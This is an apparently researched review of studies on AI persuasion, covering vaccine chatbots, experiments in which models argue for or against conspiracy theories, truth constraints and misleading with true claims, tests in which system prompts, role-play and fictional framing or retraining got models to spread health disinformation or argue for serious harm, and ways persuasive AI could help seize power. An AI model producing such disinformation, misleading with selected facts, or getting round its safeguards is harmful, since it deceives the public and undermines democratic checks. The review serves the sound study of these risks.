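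Trials of other chatbots have found increases in vaccination. In *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied people aged 65 or over in Hong Kong who had never been vaccinated against pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that can cause pneumonia. Hou and colleagues ran a trial in 180 school classes in Shanghai and Anhui Province. In *A behaviourally informed chatbot increases vaccination rates in Argentina*, Brown, Barrera and colleagues (2024) sent WhatsApp messages to adults in Chaco, a poor northern province where only a third of eligible people had received a COVID-19 booster.

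| Trial | Participants | Vaccinated, chatbot group | Vaccinated, comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 374 | 29.4% | 18.7% (standard video) |
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 | 7.1%, including bookings | 1.8%, including bookings (usual care) |
| Brown and colleagues | 249,705 | 2.3% | 1.3% (single reminder), 0.7% (no message) |

Of these three chatbots, only the Chinese one used a large language model. It ran on GPT-4 and drew its answers from a database of official health information that experts had checked. Parents could use it for two weeks, and most used it once, for about three minutes. The headline figure of 7.1% represents 92 parents. Of these, 75 had only booked an appointment and 17 had a daughter who had been vaccinated, compared with one vaccinated daughter in the other group. The researchers checked vaccinations against official records but relied on parents'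 reports for bookings. Bookings were still a reasonable thing to count, because families in the trial had to pay for the vaccine themselves and the version parents preferred often had a waiting list of six months or more.

The Chinese chatbot seems to have worked by prompting parents to act rather than by changing their minds. Almost three-quarters of the parents were already willing to vaccinate their daughters, and willingness fell slightly in both groups. But 49% of the parents in the chatbot group consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 18% of the others. This resembles the petition experiments, in which conversations increased signing mainly among people who already supported the cause. Part of the effect may have come from reminders, because coordinators sent parents the chatbot's link every four days and the comparison group got no such reminders. In Argentina,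 a single reminder raised vaccination by more than half a percentage point.

The Hong Kong trial is the best evidence that a chatbot can change behaviour more than ordinary health material does. The comparison group used a simpler chatbot that only sent videos with the same information as the government's campaign and passed questions on to staff. Everyone who reported a vaccination sent in a receipt. The more elaborate chatbot began each monthly session by asking whether the person intended to get vaccinated. It showed a video about the risks of the disease to people who said no, and one about the vaccine's safety to people who were considering it. People who were ready received the details of nearby hospitals and chose a time and place. The chatbot answered typed questions by matching keywords to prepared answers, and only 70 of the 187 people in the group asked any.

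Brown and colleagues' chatbot was even simpler. It told people whether they were due for a dose, found the nearest vaccination centre, asked them to choose a day and reminded them the evening before. Users replied by picking from a menu. The researchers counted vaccinations using government records and estimated that the service cost $46 per additional vaccination. They excluded people who had never had a COVID-19 vaccine, whom they considered probably unwilling, so the trial provides no evidence on how to reach committed refusers.

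A limit on how persuasive a language model may be would not affect the tools in Hong Kong and Argentina, because neither generates arguments. It might not make the Chinese chatbot much less effective either, if the chatbot's benefit came mainly from reliable answers and regular prompting. The evidence does not yet show whether it did, because none of these trials compared a practical assistant with an otherwise identical one that also tried to persuade.

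Researchers are starting to combine persuasion with practical help. Sehgal and colleagues told Penn Engineering that they want to test chatbots that book appointments, send reminders and contact clinicians. They are also studying AI vaccine communication in Nigeria. *Designing for Adolescent Voice in Health Decisions* (2026) describes an animated character that talks with parents, and sometimes with the adolescents themselves, about HPV vaccination and then helps them with practical obstacles. Its researchers plan to recruit 875 families and record actual vaccinations within 16 months. Only 21 families had taken part when the pilot data were published, far too few to judge whether the character works.

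### Screening, smoking and medication

Other health behaviours show a similar gap between easy and difficult steps. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a chatbot, a single AI-written message, expert-written material and no message. According to Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test, but not to have a colonoscopy, which is more invasive and harder to arrange. People spent three minutes longer with the chatbot than with the single AI message, but they rated only the single message as more effective than the experts' material.

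Chatbots can also do worse than people. The review *Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* describes a study in which researchers used an AI chatbot to promote PrEP, a medicine that prevents HIV infection, to adolescent men who have sex with men. Fewer of them booked a clinic visit or started PrEP than with strategies in which peers promoted it through their social networks. By contrast, Sehgal and colleagues cite a Chinese trial in which a chatbot increased HIV self-testing. That chatbot was part of a wider health service and was not a large language model.

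*Engaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based chatbots in digital health* lists a randomized trial that found the chatbot QuitBot effective for quitting smoking. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* reviewed 16 studies of conversational or adaptive AI for purposes such as quitting smoking, exercising and using a breathing machine for sleep apnoea, and counted 15 with positive results. This count shows the direction of the results but not their size. Most of these systems also support patients who have already decided to change, which is different from persuading people who haven't.

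### Wrong advice and lost trust

An AI that promotes vaccines could still do harm by giving wrong medical advice. In the October 2025 trial, a second AI model with access to web search checked all 15,559 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made and judged 0.4% of them, or about 60, medically inaccurate. However, an AI checker may miss some of the same errors that an AI writer makes. *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots’ Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no incorrect information in the answers of four chatbots, but found broken links, irrelevant sources and incomplete answers.

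Chatbots have done worse on general health questions. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a test of five popular chatbots in February 2025. The questions covered cancer, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance as well as vaccines, so the figure in the title is not an error rate for vaccine advice. Developers have also replaced the models since then. Bad advice matters more when people act on it without asking anyone else. George Washington University's *New Studies Raise Red Flags About Using AI Chatbots for Medical Advice* reports a survey finding that about 14 million Americans had skipped seeing a health provider because of what a chatbot told them. The Chinese vaccine chatbot had the opposite effect and sent parents to health professionals, so the design of the tool makes a difference.

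There is less evidence about trust. Li and colleagues found that trust in the Hong Kong government went up, though the reservation about outliers applies here too. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, the chatbots did not change parents' general hesitancy about vaccines or their plans for influenza and COVID-19 vaccination. Some parents may still have reacted badly. For *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) read transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy experiments and found participants who dismissed the chatbot as naive for believing official sources. They want researchers to check whether such conversations strengthen the beliefs of people who resist, and to protect the personal details that people reveal. Both concerns apply to vaccines, which people often refuse because they distrust official sources.

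### Which health bodies use chatbots, and on what terms?

Governments adopted health chatbots quickly during the pandemic. Brown and colleagues found personalised chatbots offering guidance on COVID-19 symptoms, testing and other topics in more than 100 countries, and national governments ran or commissioned at least 65 of the chatbots. Chaco's chatbot used the health ministry's phone lists and vaccination records to contact people who had not asked for messages. An ethics committee allowed the researchers to run the trial without asking for consent, partly because asking might have affected the results. Only 3.6% of recipients replied that they were not interested, though three-quarters never got past the first message.

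The World Health Organization has a chatbot called Florence. Lan, Zhu and Cheng (2026), in *Florence Chatbot Evaluations, WHO Dialogic Commitment, and Vaccination Intention*, found that people who considered it competent and emotionally responsive also saw the organization as more committed to dialogue. Those people also had stronger intentions to get vaccinated. The study measured only associations, so people who already trusted the organization may have liked its chatbot more.

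The Chinese chatbot is still a research project, built by universities with advice from local health agencies. It takes information only from health authorities such as the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention, and its "expert" mode gives references that parents can check. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine says the team plans to extend it to other countries, including Japan.

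The US government launched a much broader chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. The government promises answers "only from official government sources", and developers built the chatbot using Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok, as Legum (2026) reported in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*. Its health answers cite agencies run by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, who told a summit on launch day that AI could free patients from "medical tyranny". Gounder (2026), in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*, asked it 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other subjects, and found that it got some right and some wrong.

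Restricting a chatbot to official sources keeps out a lot of misinformation, but it makes the answers depend on whoever controls those sources. The operator can also change what the chatbot will discuss. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that America.gov at first contradicted President Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, then stopped answering certain political questions within about two days of its launch. The operator of a vaccine chatbot could change its answers just as quickly.

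## Does persuasive power favour the truth, and can it be made to?

An operator could make a chatbot spread a false belief just by rewording its instructions. In experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory, a chatbot arguing for the theory changed beliefs about as much as one arguing against it. Telling the model to use only accurate claims gave the truth an advantage, and one commercial model behaved in much the same way without that instruction. But most of the models researchers have tested will promote at least some falsehoods on request.

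There were good reasons to expect either result. True claims usually have more and better evidence behind them, and people respond to stronger arguments, which should help a debunker. But a model free to invent evidence can make up whatever would be most convincing, and someone in the middle of a chat can't easily check it.

### The same model on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,996 American adults, using the mirror-image prompts described earlier. They call arguing for a conspiracy theory "bunking". Each participant named a theory they were unsure about, so their belief could rise or fall. This also let the researchers randomly assign people to bunking or debunking, instead of comparing committed believers and sceptics, who differ in many other ways.

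The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that the research organisation FAR.AI had retrained to remove almost all of its refusals. Bunking raised belief by 13.7 points and debunking lowered it by 12.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The second experiment repeated this with 814 people and the standard GPT-4o. Bunking raised belief by 11.9 points and debunking lowered it by 12.9. OpenAI's guardrails made no detectable difference, because the standard model argued for a conspiracy theory as readily as the retrained one.

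Bunking worked on theories about COVID-19 as well as older ones, such as those about the Kennedy assassination. The effect also spilled over, as it does with debunking, so people who had discussed one theory with the bunking chatbot ended up believing somewhat more in others they had not discussed.

The averages were similar, but the sizes of individual shifts differed. In the first experiment, debunking shifted 16% of people by 40 points or more, compared with 8% for bunking, while small shifts were more common with bunking. Bunking seems to have convinced many people that their theory might have some truth to it, whereas debunking led a smaller number to largely abandon theirs. The researchers noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, but they found it again in their fourth experiment. If large changes of mind matter more than small ones, the truth does have some advantage.

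Participants in the first experiment liked the bunking chatbot better. They rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5, against 3.84 for the debunker's, and said it gave them more new information. They also found it more collaborative, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. This may be because people had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunker had to disagree with them. The second experiment had similar results, but the preference may not extend to newer models. People rated the debunker 0.23 standard deviations higher when the researchers pooled data from all four experiments, using only conversations where the model had followed its instructions. That gap did not clearly depend on how many falsehoods the chatbot had told, so it is weak evidence that people could tell when a chatbot was making things up.

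Costello and colleagues also looked at who was easiest to persuade. People who trusted AI changed their beliefs more in both directions, and people who used it often changed theirs less. Political views, age and religiosity were not reliably related to how much someone's beliefs changed.

After the bunking conversation, participants read a notice that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the whole transcript and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points and left people 5.8 points below where they had started. In the second, it lowered belief by 14.6 points and left them 3.2 points below. So people had not become attached to their new beliefs, at least not within a few minutes. But few victims of a real campaign would be corrected so soon by someone who knew exactly what they had been told.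 Because the researchers corrected everyone before they left, the experiments can't show how long the effect of bunking would last without a correction.

### When does being right help?

Truth may help mainly with people who already hold a firm view. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. The questions were so hard that students in a pre-test got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Participants then discussed five of their answers with an advisor that argued for either the right option or the wrong one.

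Across four experiments, arguing for the truth gave advisors an advantage only with participants who were already very confident in their own answer. There was no such advantage when the advisor stated an answer without discussion. This fits the conspiracy results, since Costello and colleagues deliberately chose people who were unsure. Their finding that bunking and debunking work equally well may not hold for firm sceptics, who might be much harder for a bunking chatbot to persuade.

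Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn to ignore a chatbot that keeps misleading them. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed an always-right chatbot 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the always-wrong chatbot no less often than the always-right one (48% and 38%). Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success. The questions had an answer key, which people who ask a chatbot about a cover-up or a vaccine do not normally have.

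### Telling the model to stick to the truth

In their third experiment, with 818 people, Costello and colleagues no longer allowed the standard GPT-4o to invent evidence and instructed it to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. With this instruction, called a truth constraint, the effect of bunking fell from 11.9 points to 4.55, while the effect of debunking stayed near 11.

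Part of the fall came from the 14.8% of bunking conversations in which the model made no attempt to promote the theory, despite its instructions. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. The researchers read 60 of them and found that the model had often started to lay out accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. When prompted to debunk, the model complied 99.5% of the time.

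The rest came from weaker arguments. When the model did promote the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, only 64% as large as in the second experiment.

Costello and colleagues attribute the fall largely to non-compliance, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that non-compliance accounts for only about half of it. The 14.8% of people whose chatbot did not comply moved down by 14.4 points instead of up by 11.9, which lowers the average by about 3.9 points. The other 85.2% moved up by about 4.3 points less than before, which lowers it by another 3.7. If non-compliance explained the whole fall, a propagandist could get around a truth constraint by choosing theories that the model would still argue for, and would keep the full effect. On these figures, the propagandist would still lose about a third of it.

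This experiment is weaker evidence than the others because the researchers did not preregister a separate plan for it and its participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two experiments. Differences between the groups could explain some of the fall, but probably not much, because debunking worked about as well as before. Within the third experiment, where people were randomly assigned, bunking was also weaker than debunking. When the researchers restricted that comparison to conversations in which the model would have complied with either prompt, the gap was 3.1 points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero (0.06 to 6.12).

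### Misleading people with accurate claims

The effect that remains under a truth constraint seems to come from paltering, or misleading people with true statements. To take an example from outside the experiments, a chatbot could accurately say that NASA probably recorded over its original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk, which sounds damning if the chatbot leaves out that television broadcasters kept copies.

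Bunking relied on accurate claims even when the model was allowed to lie. In the first experiment, an automated fact-checker scored 26.5% of the bunking chatbot's supporting claims as false, compared with 11.8% of the debunker's. The most accurate quarter of bunking conversations raised belief by 10.7 points in the first experiment and 11.5 in the second, almost as much as the rest. In the third, that quarter raised belief by 5.1 points.

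Models will also slant true information without any instruction to mislead. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) wrote 160 scenarios in which an institution wants someone to make a particular choice, such as enrolling in a course or buying a financial product. Each came with six facts, three for the choice and three against it. Twelve model configurations each wrote a neutral summary of the facts and another on behalf of the institution.

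When the models wrote for the institution, they rarely left out the unfavourable facts, but they tended to put the favourable ones earlier and to describe the evidence in terms that suited the institution. In one example from Giannouris and colleagues, a maximum cost of $8,900 became "just $8,900". A favourable fact was more likely to come before an unfavourable one than in the neutral summary, by 6 percentage points with GPT-5.4 and 17 with DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode. The benchmark scores the text, not its effect on readers, so it is unclear how much these changes would alter anyone's decision.

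Healthcare was one of the eight fields the scenarios covered, so a health agency that told a chatbot to increase vaccination might get slanted summaries without asking for them. Checks for false statements or missing facts would not catch the slant. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) lists other habits that such checks can miss, including "weasel words" (vague qualifiers that let a speaker avoid a firm claim) and "empty rhetoric" (fluent language with no substance).

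Costello and colleagues distinguish between the truth of each claim and the truth of the conclusion that the claims support. A constraint on individual claims is easier to build, because a second model can look up each one. But only a constraint on conclusions would stop paltering, which is misleading people with true claims, and that constraint requires the model to identify which conclusions are true. It may not be able to do so reliably. When the Gemini model generated the false claim that Charlie Kirk had not been murdered, it was presumably using the best information it had.

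### Four newer models

In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned 1,272 people to one of four newer commercial models, each with its normal safety settings. The prompts again allowed the models to invent evidence, so any restraint had to come from the developers' training and filters.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | False claims when told to promote it | Change in belief (points) |
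|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21.4% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of the bunking conversations and openly refused in another 15.6%, so participants ended up believing in the theory less. The study includes no explanation from OpenAI for this behaviour, but the result shows that a capable commercial model can remain truthful even when its prompt permits it to lie.

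The other three models were at least as good at bunking as GPT-4o had been, and they lowered belief by 17 to 25 points when debunking. Claude told far fewer falsehoods than Grok or Gemini and still raised belief the most. This suggests that a low rate of false claims is poor evidence that a model can't mislead. It doesn't prove that lying doesn't help a model persuade, because the models differ in many other ways.

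The fourth experiment also measured what people would say in public. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. Five AI models classified each post by the side it took. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would probably post against it rose by 22.2. Bunking had much less effect. The share who would probably post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, both just short of statistical significance, and by about 4 with Gemini, which could easily be chance.

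Among conversations in which the model complied, debunking changed posting about three times as much as bunking did. The ratio for all conversations was 28 to 1, but that includes GPT-5.2, which mostly debunked under both prompts. The gap remained among people whose private belief had not moved towards the chatbot's position. One likely reason is that people worry that sharing something false will hurt their reputation. Costello and colleagues conclude that debunking bots might have an advantage if both kinds competed online.

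That would limit how far a false belief spreads from person to person. However, the posts were never published, and people may behave differently on a real account. Concern for reputation would also do little to protect decisions people make in private, such as how to vote or whether to vaccinate a child.

The evidence on newer models is less direct. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) simulated a social network of AI agents and asked models to write posts supporting 540 false claims. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 2.4% of the time, Claude Opus 5 refused 0.6%, and GPT-5.5 never refused. This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.5 had lost the restraint of GPT-5.2, because writing a post in a simulation is a different task from talking a person into a belief, and the count covers only explicit refusals. Still, nobody should assume that the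 restraint carries over from one version or task to another.

### Will models argue for serious harm?

A developer might reasonably let a model argue for a conspiracy theory about the Moon landings, since it is fairly harmless. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, the Attempt to Persuade Eval, to find out which positions models will argue for. It measures whether a model tries to persuade rather than whether it succeeds, because testing arguments for terrorism on real people would be unethical.

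The benchmark has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories. The categories are harmless facts, harmless opinions, political controversies, conspiracy theories, calls to weaken human control of AI, and acts that almost everyone considers wrong, such as mass murder and human trafficking. The tested model gets a system prompt with a statement to promote, then talks to a second model playing a person who disagrees. A third model judges whether each of the tested model's replies is an attempt to persuade. It agreed with human judges 84% of the time.

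Every model argued for the harmless statements. Most also argued for the conspiracy theories, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused some of the political controversies and the calls to undermine human control. On serious harm, GPT-4o tried to persuade in 59 of 100 cases, while Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in roughly 30.

When Kowal and colleagues rewrote the same 100 topics as direct requests for help, GPT-4o refused every time. In most cases, though, it would encourage someone else to commit a violent crime that it would not help a user plan. Its developer seems to have trained it to recognise requests for dangerous assistance but not for dangerous persuasion.

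FAR.AI reported the results to the developers. Its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* says that GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts at harmful persuasion. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) reran the test in February 2026 for *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* and found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for serious harm. Gemini 3 Pro did so about 90% of the time on its low reasoning setting and about 25% on its high one. The original prompt described the exchange as a research study, which might have made the model more willing, but Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time without that line.

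Gemini's rate had gone up and down over the previous year with no clear trend, so a good score is weak evidence about the next release. The two better models were also much stricter about violence than about falsehood, and refused to promote conspiracy theories or the undermining of human control only 15% to 20% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, the next version, behaved the same way in the fourth conspiracy experiment. Refusing to recruit for a terrorist group is a separate skill from refusing to mislead people, and developers had made more progress on the first.

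Begmuratov ran part of the benchmark on four open-weight models and found that they promoted conspiracy theories 85% to 100% of the time. The safety training of the smaller models also worked less well in Uzbek. Anyone can repeat the test on a new model with Inspect Evals' *APE*, a public version of the benchmark.

### Chatbots built to give false health advice

Vaccine advice is one of the main reasons to want persuasive AI, but it is easy to corrupt. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models a system prompt telling them to answer health questions incorrectly in a formal, scientific tone. They accessed the models the way businesses do when building products on them. They then asked ten questions, twice each, such as whether vaccines are safe and whether sunscreen causes skin cancer.

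Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2 and Grok Beta gave false answers every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 8 times out of 20. The false answers included claims that vaccines are linked to autism and that HIV spreads through the air. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*, the answers used fake references and scientific jargon to appear more plausible. A visitor to such a chatbot would not see the system prompt. Modi and colleagues found they could also set up a similar chatbot in OpenAI's public store of customised versions of ChatGPT.

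The researchers did not test whether anyone believed these answers. The results still complicate the case for vaccine chatbots, because a real clinic and a fake one could use the same model, and their chatbots could sound equally professional.

Many of the same researchers later tested consumer chatbot apps. In November 2025, Modi, Alex and colleagues put 90 requests for health disinformation to six of them (*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, 2026). A third of the requests were direct, a third asked the chatbot to play a character, and a third used a fictional setting.

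| App and model | Direct request | Playing a character | Fictional setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0% | 100% | 93% |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 47% | 70% | 83% |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 63% | 33% | 83% |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 47% | 93% | 80% |

Gemini would look perfectly safe to anyone who tested it only with direct requests. Microsoft's Copilot did much worse than ChatGPT, even though OpenAI made the models behind both. They ran slightly different versions, but the gap suggests that protection depends partly on the company that deploys a model. Copilot had also become worse since 2023, when it rejected every direct request in a similar test.

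The weakness found in the earlier study may remain, despite the good results for ChatGPT and Claude in the later one. In the earlier study, the researchers wrote the system prompt, whereas in the later one they could only type messages into a finished app with its own safeguards. The later study also tested newer models, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from the app.

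Other tests of AI models in medicine have found weak safeguards. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, researchers pressed several models for medical disinformation over four rounds. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which many Chinese hospitals had connected to their clinical systems, produced nearly everything the researchers asked for. The most resistant model, a version of GPT-4o in Copilot, produced 70% of what they requested.

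### When nobody asks the chatbot to mislead

Most people who ask a chatbot about a conspiracy theory use an ordinary one that hasn't been instructed to promote the theory. FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Just Asking Questions*, tested seven chatbot versions in November 2024 by posing as someone casually curious about nine theories. Some questions were neutral, and others, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?", assumed the theory was true.

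The chatbots usually described the theory and then countered it with facts. They did so slightly more often for questions that assumed the theory was true (78%) than for neutral questions (73%), so they were not simply agreeing with the user. They were weakest on the Kennedy assassination, where they tended to present the official account and the alternatives side by side. They were firmest on theories with a racist element. FitzGerald and colleagues think that developers add protections topic by topic, partly to avoid public embarrassment, and that this approach can't keep up with new theories.

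The products also differed widely. Google's Gemini avoided 36 of the questions, most of them political. The "Fun Mode" of xAI's Grok joked about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election and left the question open. Each test was a single question, so a persistent user might have got different answers. All the models are now old.

Chatbots have more trouble with news stories than with well-known theories, because less has been written about the news. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims then spreading online, and the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. In another NewsGuard audit, *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026), researchers asked voice assistants to read out false claims. ChatGPT's voice mode did so 45% of the time and Gemini Live 50%, while Amazon's Alexa+ always declined. The audit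 attributes Alexa+'s refusals to its access to accurate news sources.

These audits don't measure belief, so they can't be compared directly with the experiments. They show that a chatbot can expose people to a falsehood by accident, through missing information or an attempt at balance. Good sources help more with these mistakes than a truth constraint, which would do little because the model doesn't detect the error.

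### Who can remove a truth constraint?

The instruction that weakened bunking in the third experiment was a few lines in the system prompt, which the deployer writes. A health agency has good reason to include those lines, since they hardly hinder debunking. Someone who wants to promote a falsehood can leave them out, as Costello and colleagues did in their other experiments. They describe the instruction as a proof of concept, not a defence against determined misuse.

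A developer can make the constraint harder to remove by training it into the model, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5.2. The deployer could then try another model, and three of the four in that experiment would have worked. The deployer could also retrain the model to remove the constraint. Kowal and colleagues got past the checks on OpenAI's retraining service and produced a GPT-4o that argued for serious harm in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the subject. Open-weight models can be retrained without going through such a service.

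Even a truth constraint that nobody could remove would have no effect on a great deal of persuasion. Such a constraint works best where the facts strongly favour one side, as with the Moon landings. For an unresolved theory, such as the laboratory origin of COVID-19, it is hard to avoid the question of who decides what counts as true.

Many political questions, such as whether to raise taxes, admit more immigrants or let a president serve a third term, have no factual answer. They depend on what people value, and each side can draw on accurate claims. Accuracy still matters in these arguments, partly because the most persuasive political chatbots have tended to be less accurate. But a fact-checker has no grounds to reject a conclusion such as "the president deserves another term". A government that wanted to stay in office could run a chatbot that gave every voter in the country only true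 statements, selected to favour the government.

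## How could persuasive AI help someone seize or keep power?

A president who wants to stay in office illegally needs other people's help. Legislators, judges, police officers and soldiers can refuse it, and voters can protest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) start from this dependence in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They worry mainly that AI systems will be able to replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse, letting a small group take power without them. They also list persuasion among the abilities that would help such a group, along with weapons design, strategic planning and hacking. Persuasion matters most while a leader still needs people to cooperate, and automation would reduce that need.

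A power grab means taking or entrenching power outside lawful checks. It can be a sudden coup, but *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research showing that democracies now erode more often because elected leaders expand their own powers.

### Swaying voters

The most familiar route is to win an election, or a referendum that removes a limit on power. A campaign has to reach voters, get them into a conversation and change how they intend to vote, close enough to polling day that the effect lasts until they vote. It doesn't have to break any law before its candidate takes office.

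*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such conversations change voting intentions. Before the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers randomly assigned 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They instructed the chatbot to be respectful and fact-based, and participants knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). About six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). People who already supported a chatbot's candidate moved only slightly.

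The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada, with chatbots for Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland, with chatbots for Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* reports that more than 5,800 people took part across the three countries. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposing voters by up to 10 points. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in 10 respondents there changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 in the United States.

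In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also report that conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs had effects of more than 10 points, and that roughly a third of the effect on candidate preference remained after a month. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts. Vargiu and Nai contrast the results with political advertising, which realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison favours the chatbots because points on a preference scale are not equivalent to points of vote share, and because the researchers had recruited people to sit through the conversations.

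As a rough calculation, suppose a campaign in an electorate of 10 million gets 500,000 people to have such a conversation, and one in 25 switches to its candidate. Those 20,000 votes would narrow the gap between two candidates by 40,000, or 0.4% of the electorate. This could decide only a close race, and getting half a million people to discuss politics with a chatbot would be difficult.

Newer systems are better persuaders, but their effects also fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with different groups of human persuaders. Five to ten months later, the AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A campaign could still benefit by timing its conversations for the last days before a vote, but a ruler who depends on public consent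 for years would have to keep persuading people.

### Staying in office past a legal limit

An incumbent who wants to stay past a term limit has to get the rule changed or ignored, and then survive the backlash. A chatbot could argue that the change is legal, that the opposition would be worse, and that protesting is pointless. The last argument may be the most useful, because the incumbent can tolerate disapproval as long as opponents stay at home.

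Bolivia illustrates how much keeping power depends on public opinion. In February 2016, about 51% of voters rejected a change that would have let President Evo Morales run again, so a swing of less than two points would have reversed the result. The constitutional court let him run anyway. After the disputed 2019 election, protests went on for weeks, some police units mutinied, and Morales resigned when the army's commander suggested it. A persuasive chatbot might have won him the referendum, but it is harder to see how one would have calmed the protests or kept the police loyal.

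There is better experimental evidence that chatbots can rally supporters than that they can discourage opponents. In the petition experiments, the most effective chatbot version raised signing by 23.7 percentage points, mainly among people who already agreed with the cause. An incumbent could use the same approach to fill a counter-demonstration. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether a chatbot could persuade people to stay away from a protest, and the original conspiracy experiments found no clear effect on willingness to join a protest.

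Opponents can use AI too. *Puppets or partners?* (2026) discusses campaigns in which real people post messages that AI has written for them. AI could help people who lack the skill to express their views persuasively, and help dissidents word criticism so that censors miss it. However, according to the same paper, the technology will probably favour wealthy groups and incumbents, who can pay for more of it.

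Some researchers think a focus on dramatic power grabs misses slower changes. Hadshar, interviewed by Qureshi for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, described how a small group with much better AI could outpace checks and balances that evolved to work at human speed. Elections might continue but matter less and less. On this account, persuasion would help mainly by keeping people from noticing or objecting. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* similarly warns that people may lose some of their ability to understand what is happening and act in their own interests.

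### Winning over a few insiders

A power grab may also depend on a handful of people, such as an officer who commands troops near the capital, an official who certifies election results, or an engineer who can alter a company's AI models. The person planning it would have to find out who could block the plan, get an AI system into regular contact with them, and persuade them without anyone raising the alarm. This would mean reaching far fewer people than an election campaign does, but influencing each of them much more.

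Persuasive AI probably can't help someone seize or keep power through short conversations. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues on evolutionary grounds that people should be hard to talk into important actions during brief contact with someone they have no reason to trust. Friends and partners probably have much more influence, but a human persuader can only spend that much time with a few people. An AI assistant could spend that much time with every official who uses it daily.

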